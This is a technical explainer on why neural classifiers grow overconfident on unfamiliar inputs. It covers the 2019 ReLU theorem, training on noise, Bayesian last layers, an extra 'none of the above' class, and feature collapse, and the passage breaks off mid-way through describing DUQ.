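# Feature collapse, overconfidence far from training data, and distance-aware uncertainty

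## Background: confidence, features and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes and attaches a probability to its choice. Users tend to treat that probability as a measure of how far to trust the answer, accepting it at 99% and having a person check it at 55%. This can fail badly for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may assign a class with near certainty to random noise, or to an object that belongs to none of its classes. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, whereas a model that reports high uncertainty lets a person intervene before anyone acts on the answer.

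Research on overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs has concentrated on two causes. Confidence can grow as an input moves away from the training data, and the network can map an unfamiliar input to the same internal features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. Since 2020 several groups have proposed classifiers whose uncertainty depends on how far an input is from the training data.

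### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph enters the network as an array of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result; training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels of the training examples. The last hidden layer produces a vector, typically of some hundreds of numbers. These are the input's *features*, $h(x)$ for an input $x$. The output layer turns them into one raw score per class, the *logit*:

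$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where the weight vector $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ belong to class $k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Softmax confidence* is the largest of these probabilities. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide a classifier at the same point because this gives two natural places to look for signs of an unusual input, the features and the logits.

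Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A cat-and-dog classifier with logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog gives cat 88%, as it would with logits of 102 and 100. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the confidence to 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many high-confidence errors to the softmax's fast-growing exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

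One might blame poor training for that figure, but part of the trouble would remain in an ideal classifier. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that $p(x \mid \text{cat})$ and $p(x \mid \text{dog})$ give the density of a particular photograph among all cat photographs and among all dog photographs. Bayes' rule then fixes the correct probability:

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat})}{p(x \mid \text{cat}) + p(x \mid \text{dog})}$$

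An ordinary picture of a cat might have a density of 1 under the cat class and 0.001 under the other class, in some unit, so the formula gives 99.9% cat. A picture of an airplane might have densities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$. Both are a billion times lower because the picture is much less typical of the training data, but the formula still gives 99.9% cat because that factor cancels out of the fraction. The probabilities have to add up to 1 over the listed classes, which don't include "neither".

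Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which concerns which of the known classes an input belongs to, from OOD uncertainty, which concerns whether the input comes from the training distribution. Softmax confidence reflects label uncertainty. Either uncertainty can be high while the other is low. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane that happens to share whatever property separates the two classes, but it should be unconfident about an ordinary photograph that shows both a cat and a dog.

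### Unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. An unusual input can still be in-distribution. For example, the process that produced the training set may occasionally produce a rare breed of cat, which is then an outlier but not a sign of a shift. Li and colleagues also separate *semantic shift*, where the input belongs to a class absent from training, from *covariate shift*, where the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as when a classifier of natural photographs receives cartoons. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, use OOD more narrowly, for inputs whose true label is not among the training classes. The wider definition has the advantage of covering familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, but the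 two shifts call for different behavior. Under a semantic shift, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so the best it can do is flag the input. Most users would prefer the right answer to a flag when one exists, as it does under a covariate shift.

Uncertainty about a label also has two sources, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with heads and tails in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves. Nobody can say which side a tossed coin will show, and studying the coin further does not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. The border between the two depends on the setting. If two species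 differ only in color, more black-and-white photographs cannot remove the uncertainty about which species is shown, but a color camera can. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the split as a modeling convention, not as something intrinsic to the data.

The standard comparison for methods that estimate uncertainty is the *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Several networks, five by default, learn the same task from different random starting weights, and the user averages their predicted probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard, although they multiply the computation for training and for every prediction by the number of networks.

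An ensemble can also be used to measure the two kinds of uncertainty, usually with entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two classes and 0 for a certain one. The entropy of the averaged prediction counts as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the separate networks' predictions as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. Suppose four networks classify a photograph and their average prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If each network predicts 50/50, all of it is aleatoric. If two networks predict 100% cat and two predict 100% dog, all of it is epistemic. A 50/50 output from a single network is not enough to tell these cases apart.

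Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would describe uncertainty about the label, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. As the number of photographs grows without limit, the uncertainty about the classifier's weights shrinks to zero, but airplanes remain just as different from cats and dogs.

### AUROC and FPR95

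Researchers test how well a strangeness score, such as 1 minus softmax confidence, detects unfamiliar inputs by computing it for a set of familiar inputs and a set of OOD inputs. They commonly summarize the results with AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

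Suppose that 20 familiar photographs have strangeness scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that four OOD photographs score 5.5, 15.5, 25 and 30. The OOD photographs score higher than 5, 15, 20 and 20 of the familiar ones, or in 60 of the 80 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Accepting 95% of the familiar photographs means accepting 19 of the 20, which sets the threshold at 19. The OOD photographs at 5.5 and 15.5 are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%. If the score of 15.5 rose to 18.5, AUROC would improve to 0.79 and FPR95 would stay the same. Raising that score to 19.5 would increase AUROC only to 0.80 but would halve FPR95 to 25%.

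Because AUROC depends only on ranks, a score can be misleading as a probability and still useful for sorting. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, noise images drew 91% confidence, but softmax confidence still separated them from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because confidence on the real digits was mostly higher. Sorting works poorly when the familiar inputs are ambiguous. Li and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used as a standard test of image classifiers, and kept those to which several labels apply. Uncertainty computed from the logits separated these from photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

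Both figures are specific to a pair of datasets, and a detector that does well against noise may do badly against inputs closer to the training data. Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the detector catches every one at the 95% threshold, it still raises about 50 false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

### When two features agree in training

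Suppose a designer wants a classifier that tells waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. Every waterbird in the training photographs is on water, and every landbird is in a forest, so the bird's shape and the background both predict the label perfectly. The shape is the *intended feature*, the one the designer meant the classifier to use. The background is a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label perfectly only because of how the pictures were collected. Waterbirds do live near water, so a representative sample would still show a weaker link. ("Feature" here means a property of the photograph, which the network's feature vector may or may not encode.) The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that which property is the shortcut depends on the purpose. For somebody sorting the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant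 feature and the bird's shape the misleading one.

Nothing in the training data favors shape over another feature that separates the classes equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Held-out pictures from the same source could not have exposed this, since rules based on shape and location give identical answers on all of them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such outcomes partly to discriminative training, in which a network can use any feature that separates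 the classes and doesn't have to learn what a realistic star or bird looks like as a whole.

A *decorrelated input* is one on which the shortcut feature and the intended feature, which agreed in training, point to different labels. For example, a duck on a forest floor has the shape of a waterbird and the background of a landbird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the widely used Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of landscapes. In its training set, bird type and background usually agree, but not always. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Sagawa and colleagues count 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training pictures. A network trained on Waterbirds therefore has a little evidence that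 background and label can disagree, which it would not have if they always agreed.

Perfect agreement also makes it harder to define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce. Young (2026), in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which a hidden coin toss decides the labels in one region of inputs, while every training example comes from another region where the toss has no influence. However large the training set grows, the uncertainty about the first region stays at exactly one bit, but a single labeled example from that region removes it. Similarly, a million more ducks on ponds would not settle whether the label follows the bird or the background, but one labeled duck in a forest would. Young concludes that some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only by data from outside the training region. Young also argues that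 ensembles can miss this uncertainty, because training can lead every network to the same predictions and leave no disagreement to measure. If all five networks in an ensemble learned the background, all five would label a duck in a forest a landbird.

The bird classifier can receive three kinds of unfamiliar input. Ming and colleagues define two of them, non-spurious OOD and spurious OOD, and the third is decorrelated input. Experiments on one kind provide little evidence about the others.

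| Input | Bird's shape | Background | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, or an unrelated object such as a cat indoors | absent | unlike training | flag it |
| A water scene with no bird, perhaps with a boat | absent | familiar, indicates waterbird | flag it |
| A waterbird on land | familiar, indicates waterbird | familiar, indicates landbird | "waterbird", or at least a flag |

Noise and unrelated objects can lie far from every training example. When does a classifier's confidence grow with that distance instead of falling? The empty water scene shares its background with all the waterbirds in the training set, and whether it stands out depends on what the network computes from it. When do the features of an unfamiliar input land among those of the training data? The duck in the forest has a familiar bird and a familiar background, and only the combination is new. If the network's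 features encode just one of the two, does measuring the distance to the training data reveal the new combination?

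## The 2019 theorem that ReLU classifiers grow certain far from their data

Many image classifiers use a nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, proves that nearly every such classifier becomes certain of some class when its input is multiplied by a large enough number. The theorem follows from the geometry of ReLU networks and requires no assumption about training.

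### The last region along a ray

A network with one input number $a$ and two hidden units is enough to show the argument. Let the units compute $u_1=\max(0,a)$ and $u_2=\max(0,2-a)$, and let the cat logit exceed the dog logit by $g=1.5u_1-u_2-2$. Each unit is either on or off (zero), which divides the number line into three stretches:

$$g(a)=\begin{cases} a-4 & \text{if } a<0\\ 2.5a-4 & \text{if } 0\le a\le 2\\ 1.5a-2 & \text{if } a>2\end{cases}$$

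Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 3, with dogs at the low end and cats at the high end. The classifier gives 98% dog at 0 and 92% cat at 3, which is reasonable. At $a=10$, far from any training input, the gap is 13 and the confidence in "cat" is about $1-2\times10^{-6}$. At $a=-10$, the gap is −14 and the confidence in "dog" is just as high.

A real network has thousands of inputs and units but the same structure. If we fix which units are on, each layer multiplies by a matrix and adds constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x)=Vx+c$. The condition that a particular unit is on (or off) is then a linear inequality in $x$. A network with $N$ hidden units gives $N$ such inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. There are at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite.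 Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure.

For an input $x$, the points $ax$ trace a ray as $a$ grows. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and from there on a single affine formula gives the logits.

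Write $V^l$ and $c^l$ for the matrix and constants of region $l$, with one row of $V^l$ per class. Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues assumes that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{a\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(ax)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(ax)}}=1.$$

To see why, let $v_r$ be the row for class $r$ in the last region along the ray. The logit of class $r$ is $a\,(v_r\cdot x)+c_r$, so the class $k$ with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ eventually has the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k(ax)}$ gives

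$$p_k(ax)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{r\neq k}e^{-a\,(v_k-v_r)\cdot x\,+\,c_r-c_k}}.$$

Every $(v_k-v_r)\cdot x$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero. The constants can only delay this. The word "almost" is needed because rows can tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$. A tie requires $x$ to be perpendicular to the difference of two rows, which has zero probability for a randomly chosen direction.

Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on the rows. But the condition can fail in a region where every unit of some layer is off, because the logits are then constant and all rows of $V^l$ are zero. The condition is also stronger than the proof requires, since two identical rows matter only if their logits tie for the largest.

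The theorem does not involve training data, and it holds equally for random weights. It applies far from the data because any training set fits inside some ball around the origin, so a large enough multiple of $x$ is far from all of it. The same reasoning works for a ray that starts at a training example and goes in almost any direction. A linear classifier also grows certain in this way, since it is a network with a single region, and adding hidden layers only changes where along the ray the last region begins.

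To measure how far an input must be scaled, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

### A classifier that becomes unsure instead

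Nothing about the softmax forces this behavior. Hein and colleagues compare the ReLU network with a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Training sets the coefficients $\alpha_{kl}$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from all examples every term is close to zero, so all logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes about $1/K$. Theorem 3.2 specifies how far is far enough. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $\alpha$ be the largest value, over pairs of classes $r$ and $k$, of $\sum_l|\alpha_{rl}-\alpha_{kl}|$. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

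$$r_{\min}^2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}.$$

With $K=10$, $\alpha=100$, $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 6.96, so at any distance above about 2.6 each of the ten classes gets a probability between 9% and 11%. Coefficients ten times as large would raise this threshold only to about 3.0, because they enter through a logarithm.

The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the distance reflects similarity in content. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel, so a radius in pixel space that excludes airplanes may also exclude most new cats. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. Later work pursued such a guarantee by measuring distance between learned features, for example with Gaussian-process output layers.

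### Images have a largest brightness

Theorem 3.1 is about unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. It applies more naturally to tables of measurements, where a weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is 1,000 times too large.

The same construction can still produce overconfidence on valid images. Hein and colleagues projected their enlarged noise images back into the range from 0 to 1. At an enlargement factor of 8, this turns about seven in eight pixels to full brightness. Standard classifiers gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images for all four datasets they tried. The CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident on ordinary noise, without the enlargement (83% on average), than on real test photographs (95%). An average of 83% is too high for noise, but it is not the steady rise in confidence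 that the theorem describes for unbounded inputs.

Correcting the probabilities afterwards with *temperature scaling* doesn't fix the problem. This method divides all logits by a constant $T$, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. In the two-unit example, $T=5$ lowers the gap at $a=10$ from 13 to 2.6 and the confidence to 93%. At $a=50$, it lowers the gap from 73 to 14.6, but the confidence is still above 99.9999%. For any fixed $T$, confidence approaches 100% as $a$ grows. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since the inputs far from the data have high confidence.

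### Other activations, normalization and transformers

Many newer networks, including transformers, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The polytope argument does not hold exactly for these networks, and a network can behave differently from its individual units. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with GELU, which behaves like ReLU far from zero. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but a network of 64 such units, trained to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, grew without bound on both sides because some units had positive input weights and others negative ones. Fourteen of 15 networks of various widths did this. The exception had only positive input weights and flattened out on the left, much like a ReLU network whose units are all off. Sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, gave bounded outputs.

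These experiments use regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to regression networks without normalization, partly because a softmax output cannot exceed 1. That bound does little to prevent overconfidence in a classifier, because diverging logits push a softmax probability toward 1.

*Layer normalization*, standard in transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input, so multiplying all the values by 1,000 has no effect on the result. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that all later layers, including the logits, then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot approach 1 as the input moves away from the training data. This requires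 that no skip connection carries the unnormalized values around the normalization. *Batch normalization*, common in image classifiers, does not have this effect, because after training it applies a fixed shift and scale computed from the training data, which is one more affine step.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves related results for regression with infinitely wide networks, averaged over random starting weights. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. With one layer normalization anywhere in a fully connected network, predictions stay bounded for every training set, and this holds for nearly all popular activation functions. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent. The paper also proves that, even with layer normalization, there can be weights that minimize the training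 loss but give arbitrarily large outputs.

Bounded logits can still be large. A logit gap that levels off at 13 leaves the confidence at $1-2\times10^{-6}$, which no user could distinguish from certainty. Layer normalization also makes a network less sensitive to the size of an input, but this does not enable it to detect that an input is too large.

The evidence on transformer classifiers is experimental. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical data in tables, includes a test on points in the plane. The confidence of a plain network and of one with skip connections rose with distance from the data, while a transformer's confidence rose in some directions and fell in others. Rocha and colleagues also discuss a finding by Kang and others, across eight datasets, that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend toward a constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. For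 a classifier, this constant is roughly the frequency of each class in training, which is usually unconfident. The finding concerns natural changes in the data, so it does not contradict a theorem about enlarged inputs, but it is a reason to doubt that the theorem describes every unfamiliar photograph.

Deep ensembles do not remove the effect, because Theorem 3.1 applies to each member. If all the networks in a five-member ensemble become certain of "cat" along some ray, their average does too. If three become certain of "cat" and two of "dog", the average confidence in "cat" tends to 60%. The ensemble therefore helps only in directions where its members disagree. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that uncertainty scores more elaborate than softmax confidence have the same problem for ReLU networks.

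### Training on noise

Since adjusting the outputs cannot work, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their method, *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images and adds a loss that penalizes the network's largest class probability on them. This penalty is smallest when all classes get equal probability. Half of the noise images come from shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixel values. Blurring then gives both kinds some larger-scale structure.

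*Adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET) goes further by searching near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident. It may change each pixel by up to 0.3, and it penalizes the confidence on the worst image it finds. For the CIFAR-10 classifier the average confidence was as follows:

| Test input | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (familiar) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
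| House numbers (SVHN) | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other classes) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |

CEDA reduces confidence on noise to the ideal 10%, but small changes to the noise can still produce highly confident predictions. ACET removes most of these. Neither method made the classifier noticeably less accurate. However, neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training set than noise does. AUROC for separating them from familiar photographs stayed at about 0.85.

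Networks trained with either method are still ReLU networks, so Theorem 3.1 still applies. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$ for MNIST. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Another remedy is to admit uncertainty about the weights. Ordinary training produces one weight vector for the output layer, although other vectors would fit the data nearly as well. A Bayesian last layer replaces it with a Gaussian distribution over vectors, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and averages the predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyze the case of two classes. If the logit gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under this distribution, the averaged probability is approximately

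$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit gap into a probability. Far along a ray the features grow in proportion to $a$. The mean gap grows in proportion to $a$ as well, but so does the gap's standard deviation, because any error in a weight is multiplied by the feature. The fraction therefore approaches a constant. In the two-unit example, suppose that the gap of $1.5a-2$ has a standard deviation of $a$. The confidence at $a=10$ is then 89% instead of 99.9998%, and it never exceeds 92% further out.

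Their Theorem 2.4 bounds the limiting confidence by $\sigma\big(\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\big)$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where it is smallest. If this variance is tiny, the bound is close to 1 and of little use.

To get the Gaussian, Kristiadi and colleagues use a *Laplace approximation*, which centers it on the trained weights and makes it narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply. This requires no retraining and, with two classes, does not change which class the classifier picks. They tested it on noise images multiplied by 2,000. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average confidence on these images fell from 99% to 17%, and AUROC for separating them from familiar photographs rose from 0.11 to 1.00. Temperature scaling left the confidence at 98%. The last-layer method failed for the MNIST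 digit classifier, with confidence staying at 99.9% and an AUROC of 0.10. Placing a Gaussian on the weights of all layers reduced the confidence to 56% and raised AUROC to 0.97, but predictions for the MNIST test set took 21.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

These results have two weaknesses. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussian partly to lower confidence on random noise, and they also tested on random noise, although at a much larger scale. Confidence also fell on familiar inputs, from 96% to 76% for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart.

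Ideally, confidence far from the data would fall to $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes, not just to a constant below 1. A second paper by the same three researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), achieves this by adding a random function with mean zero. The function behaves like infinitely many extra ReLU units whose switching points lie at regular intervals outward from the data. As an input moves away, it passes more of these points, and each adds uncertainty. The variance of the gap then grows like $a^3$ instead of $a^2$, so its standard deviation grows faster than its mean, and the confidence provably falls to $1/K$ for any number of classes. Adding a variance of $0.01a^3$ to the two-unit example barely changes the prediction at $a=10$, but lowers the confidence at $a=10{,}000$ from 92% to 56%.

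Correcting the limit matters less for inputs closer to the data. Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the extension to the hidden layers' outputs and measured FPR95 on five ordinary OOD datasets for each classifier. The average fell from 25% with the Bayesian last layer alone to 4% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning the extension on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 24%.

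### An extra class for everything else

Rashid and colleagues add a class for "none of the above". An ordinary extra class is not enough, because its logit is just one more affine function and nothing guarantees that it wins in every direction. Their method, PreLoad, computes its logit from the squares of the features,

$$z_{K+1}=w\cdot h(x)^2+b,$$

with all entries of $w$ positive. If the features grow in proportion to $a$, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to $a$ while this one grows like $a^2$. An ordinary logit of $1.5a$ overtakes every other ordinary class, but an extra logit of $0.01a^2$ overtakes it in turn at $a=150$. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class wins along almost every ray, under a condition similar to that of Theorem 3.1.

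PreLoad's extra class was trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images and tested on noise multiplied by 10,000. FPR95 was 0% on all five datasets, compared with 99% or more for standard classifiers. Networks with an ordinary extra class trained on the same images accepted between 0% and 80% of the enlarged noise as familiar, depending on the dataset. On realistic OOD images, the two methods performed about equally well. For CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 6.0% with PreLoad, 5.7% with the ordinary extra class and 51% with standard training. The squared features therefore account for PreLoad's success far from the training data, while most of the improvement on realistic images comes from showing the network unfamiliar images during training.

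PreLoad's extra class and the Bayesian last layer both depend on the features, so they can respond when an input's features are unusually large or point in an unusual direction, but they cannot distinguish two inputs with the same features. If a photograph of an airplane has the same features as a training photograph of a cat, it gets the same logits, variance and probability for "none of the above", however far apart the two photographs are in pixel space.

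## The two-moons test and DUQ: how feature collapse was identified

In an extreme case of *feature collapse*, a network gives an airplane photograph the same features as a cat photograph. The term comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The match need not be exact. If the airplane's features lie as close to those of the training cats as a new cat's features usually do, no distance threshold can flag the airplane without also flagging many cats.

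### Why training allows it

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class of a training example. The loss depends on the features only through these probabilities, so if some property of the images does not help separate the training classes, a network that drops it can reach the same loss as one that keeps it.

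Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that consist of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random flips, so a network with the single feature $h=x_1$ is optimal. This network treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although 1,000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean of $x_2$. It should flag the input if $x_2$ is a patient's blood test, but it is right to ignore $x_2$ if that number is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them whether to flag the input.

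Discarding information can also help a classifier. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes the ability to ignore irrelevant properties as a strength of classifiers. For instance, a cat classifier works better on new photographs if its features do not change with the lighting.

A property that all training images share is easy to lose, because it cannot distinguish one class from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. They model training as the minimization of

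$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where $z$ is the network's representation of the input $x$, $y$ is the label, and the mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes all information that $z$ keeps about the input, and the second rewards only information about the label. Since the fact that an image is an X-ray reveals nothing about which disease it shows, keeping this fact adds to the first term and gains nothing in the second. Yang and colleagues prove that the minimum contains no information about the domain.

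The cross-entropy loss has no term that penalizes information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. Their results suggest that the loss of information is serious but partial. Models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST digits, which look nothing like medical images, but a detector with no information would have accepted 95% of them. A detector that used the features of a network pretrained on varied images had an FPR95 of only 0.9% on images from other domains, but it accepted 79.7% of images from the right domain that belonged to unfamiliar classes. Features that retain more information are therefore not always better for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

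Research on what classifiers ignore predates the term feature collapse. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a reversible network, whose final vector contains enough information to reconstruct the input image. The classifier uses only some entries of this vector, the logits. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the unused entries from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. They found similar failures in an ordinary 152-layer network by searching for images with matching logits. They called this *excessive invariance* and attributed it to the cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use every property that bears on the label.

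These pictures were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often real photographs coincide in this way. Feature collapse also happens earlier in the network, before the logits. In the reversible network, two images with the same logits still differ in the unused entries, so a detector that measured distances between the whole vectors could tell them apart. If the features themselves coincide, no detector that compares only features can distinguish the images.

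### Comparison with far-away overconfidence

The example with two input numbers can show both failures. Suppose the network's only feature is $h=x_1$ and the logit gap between the two classes is $3h$. For comparison, suppose a distance-aware output layer uses the score $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from $h$ to the nearer of the two class averages, about 0.8 and −0.8. A score near 1 means the input is familiar, and a score near 0 means it is unfamiliar.

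| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Feature $h$ | Softmax confidence | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 1 | 95% | 0.98 |
| (1000, 0) | 1000 | about 100% | about 0 |
| (1, 1000) | 1 | 95% | 0.98 |

At (1000, 0), the feature is far from the training data, and the linear output layer becomes nearly certain because of that distance. Replacing it with the distance-aware layer fixes this. At (1, 1000), the feature is unchanged, so no output layer can detect the change in input, and only changing the earlier layers can help.

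The same group supported this with trained networks in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They tested two Gaussian-process output layers, which are supposed to become less certain away from the training data. On an ordinary convolutional network, one layer classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but separated them from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. The other layer's AUROC was 0.876. Both AUROCs rose to about 0.96 on a network with constraints that encourage it to preserve distances. That network also had a different architecture, so the constraints may not account for the whole improvement. The training objective for these output layers also directly rewards mapping inputs close together, which adds to the effect of the labels.

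*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect OOD inputs from a network's later layers. This is true if the collapse is complete, but an AUROC of 0.876 suggests that OOD and in-distribution features often still differ somewhat.

### How DUQ works

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the linear output layer and the softmax with distances to one point per class. Like the model that Hein and colleagues analyzed, it is a form of RBF network, but it measures distances between features instead of pixels and compares an input with these class centers instead of every training example. Researchers tried RBF outputs for image classifiers in the 1990s but abandoned them because they were hard to train.

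The center of class $c$ is a vector $e_c$ with $n$ entries, called the *centroid*. DUQ multiplies an input's features $h(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$ and computes the score

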